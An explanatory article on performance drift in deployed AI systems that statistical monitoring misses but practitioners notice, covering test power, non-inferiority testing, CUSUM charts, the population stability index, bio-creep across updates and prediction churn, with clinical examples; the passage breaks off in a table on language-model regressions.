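# Drift in deployed AI systems that passes statistical monitoring but is noticed by experienced practitioners

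## What is monitored after an AI system is deployed

Model drift is any change over time in how a deployed AI system performs or behaves, whether the cause is a change in the model, its surroundings or the world. Organisations that run such systems usually look for drift by tracking a few statistics and investigating when one leaves its accepted range. Practitioners are people with long, repeated experience of both the task and the system, such as clinicians, operators, expert testers or heavy professional users. They see the system's output case by case, and sometimes report that it behaves differently while every tracked statistic is still within its accepted range.

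The Mayo Clinic's radiology department runs 17 image-analysis algorithms that it developed itself. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes one that outlines the arteries of the neck and the base of the brain on CT scans, so that staff can make three-dimensional renderings. Through much of 2024, the monthly share of runs that failed outright kept climbing, but the running average on the same chart stayed below 5%, which the team considered reasonably low. The advanced imaging specialists who correct the outlines before rendering had to draw the arteries from scratch whenever the algorithm produced nothing, and they often filed a ticket. The median turnaround was 19 minutes with a machine-made outline and 44 minutes without one.

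Each ticket looked like an isolated problem, and the team found the common cause only in its annual review. Many of the failures came from the large images and thin slices that new photon-counting CT scanners often produce. The algorithm had been developed using only data from an older type of scanner. The team stopped sending it images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and began building a new model.

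This case is mild because a missing outline is an obvious fault, and anyone who read the monthly figures rather than the average could have seen the rise. Drift is harder to detect when the output arrives and looks normal but differs from what it was a month ago.

### The parts of a monitored system

A hypothetical triage model in an emergency department uses what the nurse records when a patient arrives (age, heart rate, blood pressure, complaint) to estimate the probability that the patient will need intensive care within a day. If the probability is 20% or more, a red flag appears on the screen.

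The model is the function, learned from past cases, that turns those inputs into a probability, which is its prediction. The software around the model is the harness, which here includes the code that fetches and converts the readings, the 20% threshold and the screen. In a chatbot or coding assistant, the harness consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's text), the tools, the memory and the settings. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) argues that clinical behaviour depends on such details as much as on the trained model, and advises laboratories to reassess a performance claim whenever someone changes a threshold or an input mapping.

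A label is the true answer for a case, in this example whether the patient did go to intensive care. By comparing predictions with labels a team can compute a performance indicator, a number that it tracks as a sign of how well the system works. Accuracy is one. User approval is another, and it needs no labels at all. An indicator means little without something to hold it against, so the team also picks a reference version: an earlier model version, or an earlier period. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in their review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the usual rule as an inequality, which in simplified notation is

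m(current) < m(reference) − δ

where m is the indicator and δ the drop that the team will put up with. The tolerance is the range within which m may move without raising an alarm, and the alarm sounds when the inequality holds. With a reference accuracy of 90% and a δ of three points, a month at 88% passes in silence. How much that silence is worth depends on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real.

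Some monitoring schemes have two limits. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, written for an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe a warning threshold and a higher action threshold. They leave the values to be set according to the clinical context, because false positives are more acceptable in a screening tool than missed cases are in a diagnostic tool.

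Many deployed AI systems lack systematic monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. At workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025, participants were still asking whether anyone had established a baseline, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). A dashboard may therefore show no breach because nobody has defined what counts as one.

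### Four ways to drift

X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. P(X) is the mix of patients who arrive, P(Y) is the share who turn out to need intensive care, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a patient with given readings needs it. Each of these can change, and so can the system itself.

If a care home opens nearby, the average patient arriving may be older. This changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), since a patient of a given age with given readings fares as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the model was already well fitted for older patients, its individual predictions are as good as before. But more patients now cross the 20% line, say 18 in every hundred instead of 12, so the department has 50% more flags to handle. Rotalinti and colleagues describe this possibility, in which the ranking of patients stays stable while the number above a treatment threshold shifts. They also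 show that covariate shift can do direct damage, citing a breast-screening evaluation in which recall rates tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images, although the AI model had not changed.

Suppose a winter virus doubles the share of arrivals who need intensive care, from 10% to 20%, while patients who need it and patients who don't each look the same on arrival as before. This is label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. By Bayes' rule, the odds for every patient rise by the same factor, (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 2.25, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% now has an actual risk of 36%. The order of the patients stays the same, so an indicator that measures only ranking will not change. But the model loses calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. Guan and colleagues cite a study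 of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years in which ranking held up but calibration worsened.

P(Y|X) can also change by itself, which is concept shift. The hospital opens a unit where ward staff can ventilate patients, and people who would once have gone to intensive care no longer do. The model returns the same probability for the same patient as last year, and is now wrong. (Label shift moved P(Y|X) as well, as the 36% shows. What separates the textbook kinds is largely what each of them holds fixed.)

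Finally, the system can change while patients and medicine stay the same. The vendor might ship a new model version, an administrator might lower the threshold to 15%, an interface might start sending temperatures in Fahrenheit, or a fault on one server might garble some of the answers. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding assistant, Claude Code, from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze during long periods of thinking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists this as one of three changes around the model that caused weeks of user complaints. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, had not changed, so the software developer Simon Willison (2026) placed the fault in the harness, the software around the model.

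Terminology varies. Researchers who work on data streams tend to call every kind of change "concept drift", whereas in a widely used 2012 scheme, described in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), "dataset shift" covers every kind and "concept shift" only one. Rotalinti and colleagues count an edited decision threshold as concept drift. It seems better to treat it separately because the remedy is different. An edited threshold will show up in a change log, whereas a change in medical practice may require a retrained model. In practice, several causes also occur together. Once a sepsis model is in use, staff intervene earlier, which changes the patients' physiology, the tests that clinicians order and the link between readings and outcome. Rotalinti and colleagues say that determining how much of a decline each cause explains is still an open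 problem.

### Labels that come late or never

Checking the inequality above requires labels. The triage model's labels arrive within a day, which is unusually fast. For a model that predicts whether a patient will develop diabetes within five years, they take five years to arrive.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed labels can keep a monitor from detecting drift. It simulated a mental-health classifier with a detector that fired when precision, the share of positive predictions that were right, fell more than 5% below baseline. With instant labels, the detector fired shortly after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired before the simulation ended. Monitoring the inputs did not help either, because a measure of divergence across 22 input features gave sporadic alerts even at baseline, with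 no relation to the size of the drift, and tests on the three most influential features found nothing. This is one simulated classifier, so the result shows that precision monitoring and input monitoring can fail together, but not how often they do.

Other labels never become available. Where radiologists read every chest X-ray, a hospital can compare their reports with the AI's. This after-the-fact comparison was the most common form of monitoring among the 16 radiologists whom Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. A radiologist's report is only a proxy for the truth, and if the AI signs off normal X-rays alone, the hospital doesn't have even that. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore suggests that radiologists keep reading a random selection. Rao and colleagues note that there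 is often no reliable reference for judging whether a language model's answer is correct.

Teams monitor the data they can get, comparing current inputs or outputs with past ones and raising an alarm when the statistical distance passes a limit. This distance is a poor guide to harm. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a failure that empties a whole group of data columns might have little effect on performance, while a short delay in refreshing another input may badly degrade it.

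Some monitoring teams instead count things that should track quality, such as how often clinicians override the system or how often anyone uses it. At Mayo, the weekly count of runs for one brain-imaging algorithm fell to zero, and staff traced this to a renamed scan type that the routing software no longer recognised. That crude count worked well, but subtler ones were less reliable. Radiologists can formally accept or reject some results, and Cook and colleagues think these clicks are probably their most accurate measure of use, but a radiologist can also read a result without clicking. Clicks for a body-composition algorithm once rose sharply because one new user had been clicking on the wrong algorithm's results.

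Some monitoring methods need true labels for only part of the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats the model's own predictions as provisional labels and uses a small set of true labels to correct the resulting bias. Its argument for keeping some true labels is a good one, because methods without any must make assumptions about the model's calibration to guarantee a limit on false alarms, and calibration can also drift.

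### Score, behaviour and work

A person who says that a system "has got worse" may mean one of three things. The first is that its performance indicator is lower than it was for the reference version. The second is that it gives different outputs from before, either for the same cases or across the cases it receives overall. The third is that people now have to check or redo work, wait, or rephrase requests where they did not have to before.

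None of these implies another. After the new ventilation unit opens, the triage model's score falls although it treats every patient exactly as it did. A vendor may reword an explanation that no one reads, which changes behaviour and leaves the work alone. And work can change because a department has lost two nurses. The term operational change covers a change in a system's behaviour that alters how people must work with it, whether or not a metric moves. (Rao and colleagues use "operational monitoring" for something else, the upkeep of infrastructure.)

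Some monitoring frameworks also cover the work a system is meant to support. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework in use at Stanford Health Care, which has separate headings for system integrity, performance and impact, where impact means whether clinicians and patients still benefit. However, Rao and colleagues found that human factors took up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of the published literature, and read this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

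In this kind of drift, an indicator stays within δ of its reference value even though the system's outputs have changed and practitioners must work differently as a result. At Mayo the running average stayed low, but scans from the new machines often came back without an outline, and a case without one took 25 minutes longer at the median. The average and the tickets were both correct because they described different things. Practitioners can still be mistaken about a system's behaviour, or blame the system for a change in their work that has some other cause.

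## How much change a statistical tolerance lets through

When a monitoring team reports "no significant change", it has found a difference no larger than chance might produce in a sample of that size, so real performance may still have fallen. How far it can fall before the team is likely to notice depends mainly on how many labelled cases the team has and what it compares them with.

### A three-point fall and 500 test items

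Suppose that version A of a model answers 80% of questions correctly and version B answers 77%. A team tests each version on its own random set of 500 questions. The measured accuracies will differ from the true ones because each set will, by chance, contain more or fewer than the expected number of questions that the version gets wrong. The typical size of this sampling error is the standard deviation of the measured accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. It is about 1.8 percentage points for A, 1.9 for B, and 2.6 for the difference between them.

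At the usual 5% level, the team calls a difference significant if two equally good versions would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time. Here the gap has to exceed 1.96 × 2.6, or about 5.1 points. The true fall is only three points, so the team detects it only when sampling error exaggerates it by more than two points. The chance of this, called the test's statistical power, is about 21%. In the other 79% of cases the team reports no significant change, although version B makes 23 errors per hundred answers, up from 20 for version A.

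A confidence interval describes such a result more fairly than "not significant" does. If the measured fall is exactly three points, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about two points to a loss of about eight. Reporting this interval makes it clear that the team cannot tell a small improvement from a serious decline.

The number of items that each version needs for 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] ÷ (pA − pB)²

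where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With the figures above, n is about 2,900. Because the difference is squared, a fall half as large takes about four times as many items, roughly 11,500 per version. With 500 items, a fall has to reach about 7.5 points before the team has an 80% chance of finding it.

This calculation applies when any fall in performance is worth detecting, but a team with a tolerance only needs to detect falls larger than that tolerance. Dolin and colleagues propose a test for this case. It starts from the assumption (the null hypothesis) that performance has dropped by no more than a chosen amount, δ, and raises an alarm only if the data make that assumption implausible. If δ is three points and each version answers 500 items, a true fall of five points raises the alarm only about 19% of the time at the one-sided 5% level. The fall must be almost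 ten points before that chance reaches 80%. A manager who has approved a three-point tolerance may not realise that, because of sampling error, a fall must exceed three points by a further margin before the test is likely to detect it.

The team could instead skip the test and raise an alarm whenever the measured fall exceeds three points. It would then catch the five-point fall 78% of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in 12% of comparisons between equally good versions. With 500 items, no threshold avoids both problems. Dolin and colleagues call every outcome short of an alarm "Accept", meaning that the null hypothesis stands. This is common shorthand, but a team that takes it literally will treat a shortage of labels as evidence of stability.

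Practitioners would not necessarily notice a change that the test misses. A clinician who sees 20 of these cases a day would meet an average of 4.6 errors instead of 4, a difference nobody could detect by counting. If practitioners do notice a change of this size in the average, they must be noticing something about the errors that is more conspicuous than their number.

### Testing both versions on the same items

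In an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of tasks outside live use, the team can give both versions the same tasks. Many tasks are so easy that both versions get them right, or so hard that both fail. These tasks no longer add noise to the comparison, which now depends only on the tasks that exactly one version gets right.

Suppose only A is right on 6.5% of items and only B is right on 3.5%. The difference is still three points, but its standard deviation with 500 items drops from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the power rises from 21% to about 56%. For 80% power, the team needs about 870 items answered by both versions, instead of 2,900 for each.

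Pairing helps less when the two versions succeed on different items. If 30% of the items are answered correctly by exactly one version, and the difference is still three points, the team needs about 2,600 items, only slightly fewer than with separate sets. Even a single version of a chatbot will give different answers from one run to the next if it draws them partly at random.

Pairing also cannot detect drift when the world has changed but the model has not, because a stored case with a stored label gives the same result as last year. The Mayo Clinic's artery-outlining algorithm would have kept its score on a fixed set of scans from the older machines, no matter how often it failed on scans from the new ones.

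### Requiring evidence of sameness

All these tests assume stability until the data contradict it, so a team with few labels gets few alarms. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the current version is worse than the reference by δ or more, and the team may call it "no worse" only if the data rule that out. To check this, the team calculates a confidence interval for the fall in performance and sees whether the upper end lies below δ. An equivalence test must also rule out an improvement of δ or more, so the whole interval must lie between −δ and +δ. This suits quantities for which a change in either direction is a problem, such as the share of patients that a triage model flags.

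The table compares the three tests for a model with 80% accuracy, using a three-point margin and separate items for each version. The first test is two-sided at the 5% level. The others use one-sided tests at the 5% level, and the equivalence test requires two.

| What the team tries to show | What is really the case | Chance of success with 500 items per version | Items per version for an 80% chance |
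|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy has changed | It has fallen by 3 points | 21% | about 2,900 |
| Accuracy has not fallen by 3 points or more (non-inferiority) | No change | 32% | about 2,200 |
| Accuracy has not moved by 3 points or more either way (equivalence) | No change | 0% | about 3,000 |

The zero is exact because, with 500 items per version, the equivalence test's interval extends about 4.2 points on either side of the measured difference and can never fit inside a margin of three points. A team in this position cannot show that its system is stable, even if nothing has changed.

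The number of labelled items needed to show non-inferiority rises steeply as the margin tightens, reaching about 20,000 per version for a one-point margin. Testing both versions on the same items reduces the number. If exactly one version is right on 10% of the items, about 690 shared items are enough for the three-point margin. But a hospital that waits years for outcomes, or pays specialists to produce labels, may not have even that many. The non-inferiority test is still worth running there, since an inconclusive result at least reveals the shortage of labels.

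### Control charts

Monitoring is also repeated, so a rule that rarely gives a false alarm in a single comparison can give many over a year of weekly comparisons. Factories have long handled this with control charts, which plot an indicator over time with limits around its normal level. In the most common form, the Shewhart chart, the limits are three standard deviations (3σ) above and below the mean. A point outside them is a signal to investigate.

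If the readings are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance, which makes one false alarm in 370 readings on average. The price of so few false alarms is slow detection of small shifts. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before a signal, for the Shewhart chart and for the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM:

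| Lasting shift in the mean | Shewhart chart, 3σ limits | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Suppose a team measures a deployed model's accuracy every week on 400 labelled cases. If accuracy is normally 80%, σ is two percentage points and the control limits are 74% and 86%. After a lasting fall to 79%, a shift of 0.5σ, the Shewhart chart takes an average of 155 weeks, or about three years, to signal the change, while the CUSUM takes 38 weeks. For a fall to 78%, the averages are 44 weeks for the Shewhart chart and 10 for the CUSUM.

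Teams can make a Shewhart chart more sensitive by adding rules about patterns, such as a long run of points on one side of the mean. According to the chapter, these rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

### How the CUSUM works

On a Shewhart chart each reading counts by itself, so ten slightly low weeks in a row are ten separate non-events. The CUSUM adds them up. To look for an upward shift, the team processes each new reading x as follows:

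1. Express it as a distance from the normal mean μ in standard deviations: y = (x − μ)/σ.
2. Subtract an allowance k from y and add the result to the running total C.
3. If the total is now negative, set it to zero.
4. Signal if the total exceeds a threshold h.

The new total is max(0, C + y − k). To detect a fall in an indicator such as accuracy, the team keeps a second total with the sign of y reversed, max(0, C − y − k). The figures in the table are for a chart that uses both totals, with k = ½ and h = 5.

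The chapter's example has 15 simulated readings with a σ of 5. The mean is 50 for the first seven and about 56.5 after that. No reading falls outside the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. After the seventh reading the upward total is 0.14. The eighth is 59.8, which is 1.95 standard deviations above 50, so the total becomes 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The next four readings, 59.5, 59.3, 55.7 and 57.2, raise the total to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. The chart signals at the twelfth reading, the fifth since the shift, although none of those five would look odd by itself.

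The allowance, k, keeps ordinary noise from building up in the total. While the mean stays at its normal level, y averages zero and the total falls by an average of k per reading until it reaches zero. After a lasting shift of one sigma, y averages 1 and the total gains about half a unit per reading, so it reaches 5 after about ten readings, close to the 10.4 in the chapter's table. A single bad week raises the total once, and normal weeks afterward bring it back down.

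The value of k determines which size of shift a CUSUM chart detects fastest. According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026), setting k to half the shift of interest gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same rate of false alarms. A team looking for half-sigma shifts would therefore set k to ¼ and raise h to keep false alarms rare. The CUSUM is slightly slower than a Shewhart chart at detecting large, sudden faults, and teams often run both.

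A model update is an obvious time to monitor more closely, and the chapter describes a simple way to do so. After restarting a process, the operator starts the totals at h/2 instead of zero. With these settings, the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift drops from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average interval between false alarms drops only from 465 readings to 430.

The CUSUM does not require labels, so a team can apply it to a measure of the inputs or to how often clinicians disagree with the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applied it to simulated streams of radiology images. A neural network turned each image into a list of features, and the chart tracked the daily average distance of those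 features from the training data. Halfway through, the researchers raised the share of unsuitable images. The chart signalled within a day when children's chest X-rays entered a stream of adult ones, and within a few days when CT scans in the wrong plane appeared. These changes are large, so the simulation is weak evidence that the method would detect subtle ones.

All the delays above assume independent readings and a known, fixed μ and σ. Hospital data rarely meet these assumptions. Patients differ between winter and summer, so a CUSUM with a fixed target will eventually signal a seasonal change. Teams therefore have a good reason to update the reference as the data change, but doing so creates a different weakness.

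### A reference that moves with the drift

Suppose a team compares each week's accuracy with the mean of the previous four weeks, with a tolerance of two points. If accuracy falls by 0.2 points a week, then, leaving sampling error aside, the current week is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 points below the previous four. The average gap is 0.5 points every week, so the alarm never sounds, even though accuracy falls by 10.4 points in a year.

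In general, if accuracy falls by r points a week and the reference is the mean of the previous w weeks, the gap between them settles at r(w + 1)/2. With w = 4 and a tolerance of two points, a steady loss of less than 0.8 points a week never sets off the alarm. A 52-week window is safer. In the example, where accuracy falls by 0.2 points a week, it would set off the alarm because the gap would eventually reach 5.3 points. But even that window would let through a steady loss of just under four points a year. A fixed reference would have shown a fall of more than two points in the example by the eleventh week.

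Zamzmi and colleagues also note that moving-window methods tend to detect small, gradual shifts poorly, and they prefer the CUSUM for this reason. The CUSUM keeps that advantage only while its target, μ, stays fixed. If software recalculates μ from the last four weeks, μ falls along with the decline. It is sensible to keep the rolling comparison for sudden faults and add an occasional check against a fixed reference.

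Someone who has used the system for a year may remember how it worked at the start, which the rolling chart no longer shows. But memory is unreliable, and a decline of 0.2 points a week is as hard to notice on the ward as it is on the chart.

### Bio-creep: small losses from one version to the next

The same thing happens in larger steps when a developer compares each new version only with the one before it. If the rule permits a loss of two percentage points per update, five updates can take a model from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, which can arise when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one.

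The FDA proposed in 2019 that makers of medical AI could agree on an update procedure in advance and then release changes without a separate review of each. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated several such procedures. They judged each model by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

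In the first simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update meets the definition of acceptable, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points.

The results depended on which earlier version each update was compared with. When an update only had to pass against the last approved version, specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9% and sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5% after about nine updates on average. When it had to pass against every version approved so far, with stricter control of errors over the whole series of tests, both measures stayed near 78%. Comparing updates with the original version alone worked about as well.

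Feng and colleagues designed this simulation to provoke bio-creep, so it shows that creep can happen under a reasonable-looking rule but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice. It also shows that reversing the burden of proof is not enough to prevent creep. Each update passed a non-inferiority test, but the loss accumulated because every approval lowered the standard for the next update.

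Comparing with the original model is not always the better choice. In a second simulation in the same paper, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original model, at about 70% on both measures, soon became too easy a standard. When updates were compared only with it, the manufacturer released about 42 of them and ended with a model at 75%. Comparing with the last approved version led to a model at 80%, as did the policies that required an update to pass against all earlier approved versions.

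Those stricter policies also have a drawback. When every proposed model was a large improvement, they delayed approval. Average specificity over the whole run was about 75.5% under these policies and 77% when each model was compared with the last approved version. At least in the simulation, that is a small loss in exchange for protection against creep.

The protection also depends on stable conditions. In a further test, Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of the models change over time, and the stricter policies performed poorly because bad updates looked good at certain moments. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), states that such procedures control the error rate only if the data are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts might carry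 out a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### The population stability index

When labels are missing, a team may monitor the inputs and accept a certain amount of movement in them. Banks have a standard measure for this, the population stability index, which they use to check whether current loan applicants still resemble the people on whose data a credit model was built. Analysts divide a variable such as income or age into groups. If q is a group's share in the reference data and P its share now, the index is the sum over all groups of

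(P − q) × ln(P/q)

The population stability index is zero when every share is unchanged and grows as the new shares move away from the old ones. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the customary reading, which it credits to Lewis: a value below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one.

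These bands allow sizeable changes. Suppose a triage model's reference data have four age groups with 25% of patients in each. A year later, the youngest group makes up 15% and the oldest 35%, while the middle two stay at 25%. The youngest group contributes (−0.10) × ln(0.6) = 0.051 to the index and the oldest contributes 0.10 × ln(1.4) = 0.034. The total is 0.085, which counts as no substantial change, yet if total arrivals are constant, the department now sees 40% more patients from the oldest group.

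The cut-offs have little justification. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people apply them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss changes, even though a high value at a bank can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve. Both error rates depend on the sample size and the number of groups, but the cut-offs are not adjusted for either. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that when the population is stable, a suitably rescaled index approximately follows a chi-square distribution, so an analyst can calculate how large a value chance would produce.

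With 50 cases in ten equal groups, the index averages about 0.18 when nothing has changed and exceeds 0.25 in roughly one sample in five. With 2,000 cases in four groups, chance alone would rarely produce a value above 0.004. The 0.085 in the triage example is about twenty times that, yet it still falls in the lowest band. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) describes the same two faults in banking, where the fixed cut-offs flag models for rebuilding too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

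Thresholds also vary between tools. The statistics software company Minitab, in *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, calls two distributions severely different at an index of 0.2, not 0.25. It adds that the index tends to rise with sample size, so larger thresholds might suit larger samples. But when the population is stable and the number of groups is fixed, the index tends to fall as the sample grows, because chance contributes less to it.

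An ordinary significance test would not solve the problem, because in a large population it can raise an alarm over a change that few analysts would want flagged. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 clients, of whom 50% were men when it built its model and 50.5% are men now. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that a stable population would show a difference this large only about once in 670 samples.

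Better designs make the user state how much change is acceptable. One measure that du Pisanie and colleagues review compares the largest relative change in any group with a limit that the bank sets according to how much it could lose. In the triage example the largest change is 40%, which a limit of 25% would catch. Potgieter and colleagues propose a statistic whose critical values depend on the sample size, the number of groups and the user's tolerance for risk. Minitab advises users to consider changing the thresholds according to how well they correspond to the model's performance, but measuring that performance again requires labels.

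## How behaviour can change while the average score stays the same

A system's accuracy can stay at 90% while its behaviour changes, because many different patterns of right and wrong answers have the same average. This can happen even if accuracy is measured more precisely by labelling more cases.

### Errors that move to other cases

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 cases a month into normal and abnormal and gets 100 of them wrong, all in category A. The operator who reviews the output has learned this, so she checks A closely and catches 90 of the errors. Then the vendor releases an update. The new version gets every A case right but makes 100 errors in category B. The operator only skims B because the old version made no errors there, so she catches just 10.

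| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Errors in A (caught) | 100 (90) | 0 |
| Errors in B (caught) | 0 | 100 (10) |
| Uncaught errors | 10 | 90 |

The number of uncaught errors is the sum of e × (1 − c) over all categories, where e is the number of errors in a category and c is the share of them that the operator catches. Accuracy depends only on the total of e. When errors move from a category where the operator catches a large share to one where the operator catches a small share, uncaught errors increase but accuracy stays the same. To keep uncaught errors at 10 after this update, the new version could make only about 11 errors in B, for an accuracy of 98.9%.

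The two versions give different outputs on 200 of the 1,000 cases: the 100 in A that the old version got wrong and the 100 in B that it got right. Prediction churn, the share of cases on which two versions give different outputs, is therefore 20%. If every case has one right answer, two versions can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so churn cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For two versions with 90% accuracy, churn can be anything from 0 to 20%, and this example has the maximum.

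A team can measure churn without labels or categories by running both versions on the same inputs, as long as the old version is still available. But churn doesn't distinguish good updates from bad ones. An update that moved all the errors from B back to A would also have a churn of 20%, even though it would cut uncaught errors from 90 to 10. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) therefore distinguishes between three kinds of flip: wrong to right, which is welcome; one wrong answer to another, which is harmless; and right to wrong, which is called a negative flip. The change in accuracy is the share of cases that go from wrong to right minus the share of negative flips, which here is 10% − 10% = 0.

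A negative flip in one component doesn't always reach the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined a question-answering system in which one component finds passages and a language model reads them. When a newer retriever called BGE replaced the keyword search, 143 questions lost the relevant passage from the top ten results. Only 24 of those questions went from a right answer to a wrong one, because the model had already been answering the other 119 wrongly. Across the three replacement retrievers tested, the model had originally answered 79 of the affected questions correctly (some may be counted more than once), and it got 76 of those wrong after the change.

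### Why retraining moves errors

Milani Fard and colleagues introduced the concept of prediction churn in 2016. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) used the term for a general problem with neural networks, in which retraining after a minor change, or none, alters the predictions. According to *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021), random starting weights, the random composition of training batches, data preprocessing and hardware can all contribute. The same training procedure can therefore produce models that give very different predictions for the same case.

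*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) relates changes in behaviour at a stable average score to the many models that perform almost equally well overall but disagree on individual cases. An update may replace one such model with another. A training objective that measures only average error does not favour the model that agrees with the old version.

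Developers can add such a preference, for example through distillation, which trains the new model partly to reproduce the old one's outputs. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, showed that this is equivalent to training with an explicit limit on churn. But a model trained this way also tends to copy the old model's mistakes.

### Updates that disrupt a working partnership

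In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when people who have learned when to trust a model are given a different one. They define an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example above, the new version is right on 800 of the 900 cases the old one got right, so compatibility is 89%. An update that introduces no new errors scores 100%.

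They built an online game to test the effect on people. Workers hired through Mechanical Turk decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned four cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could instead pay for a perfect answer, for a net reward of zero. Someone who always accepted Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on objects that were both blue and square.

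After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the rule behind the errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which might, for example, confine the errors to small blue squares. A third got an incompatible update, which made errors on objects Marvin used to get right. The compatible update raised the teams' earnings. Until they learned the new error pattern, teams with the incompatible update earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

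Before the update, a worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all of the new version's errors fell outside the old problem area, a worker who kept to the old rule would earn an average of 0.2 cents per object, even though Marvin was now right more often.

The game is a simplification because nobody could become an expert at the task, players got feedback after every object, and Marvin's errors followed a short rule. A clinician who seldom learns the outcome might take much longer to relearn, but might also spot an error using medical knowledge, which the game excluded by design.

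In a second set of experiments, Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Performance improved every time, but compatibility was only between 40% and 76%. Most updates are smaller than a jump from 200 to 5,000 examples, so compatibility would probably be higher after a routine release.

They also proposed a remedy, which is to train the new model to minimise

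L + λ × D

where L is the usual training loss and D is the same loss counted only on cases that the old model got right. A larger λ makes new errors more expensive without rewarding the new model for copying old ones. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in performance, but high compatibility sometimes cost a good deal more.

### Regressions between recent language models

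Much of this early work used fairly small classifiers. In 2026 several groups measured the same effect in language models, where it is harder to isolate because the answers vary from run to run.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if the share of correct answers differed between versions by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. To check for chance results, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with shuffled version labels and almost never found a reliable change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared smaller open models on 2,000 questions with ten answers each, using a similar but somewhat looser criterion.

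| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | Xu and Wu |
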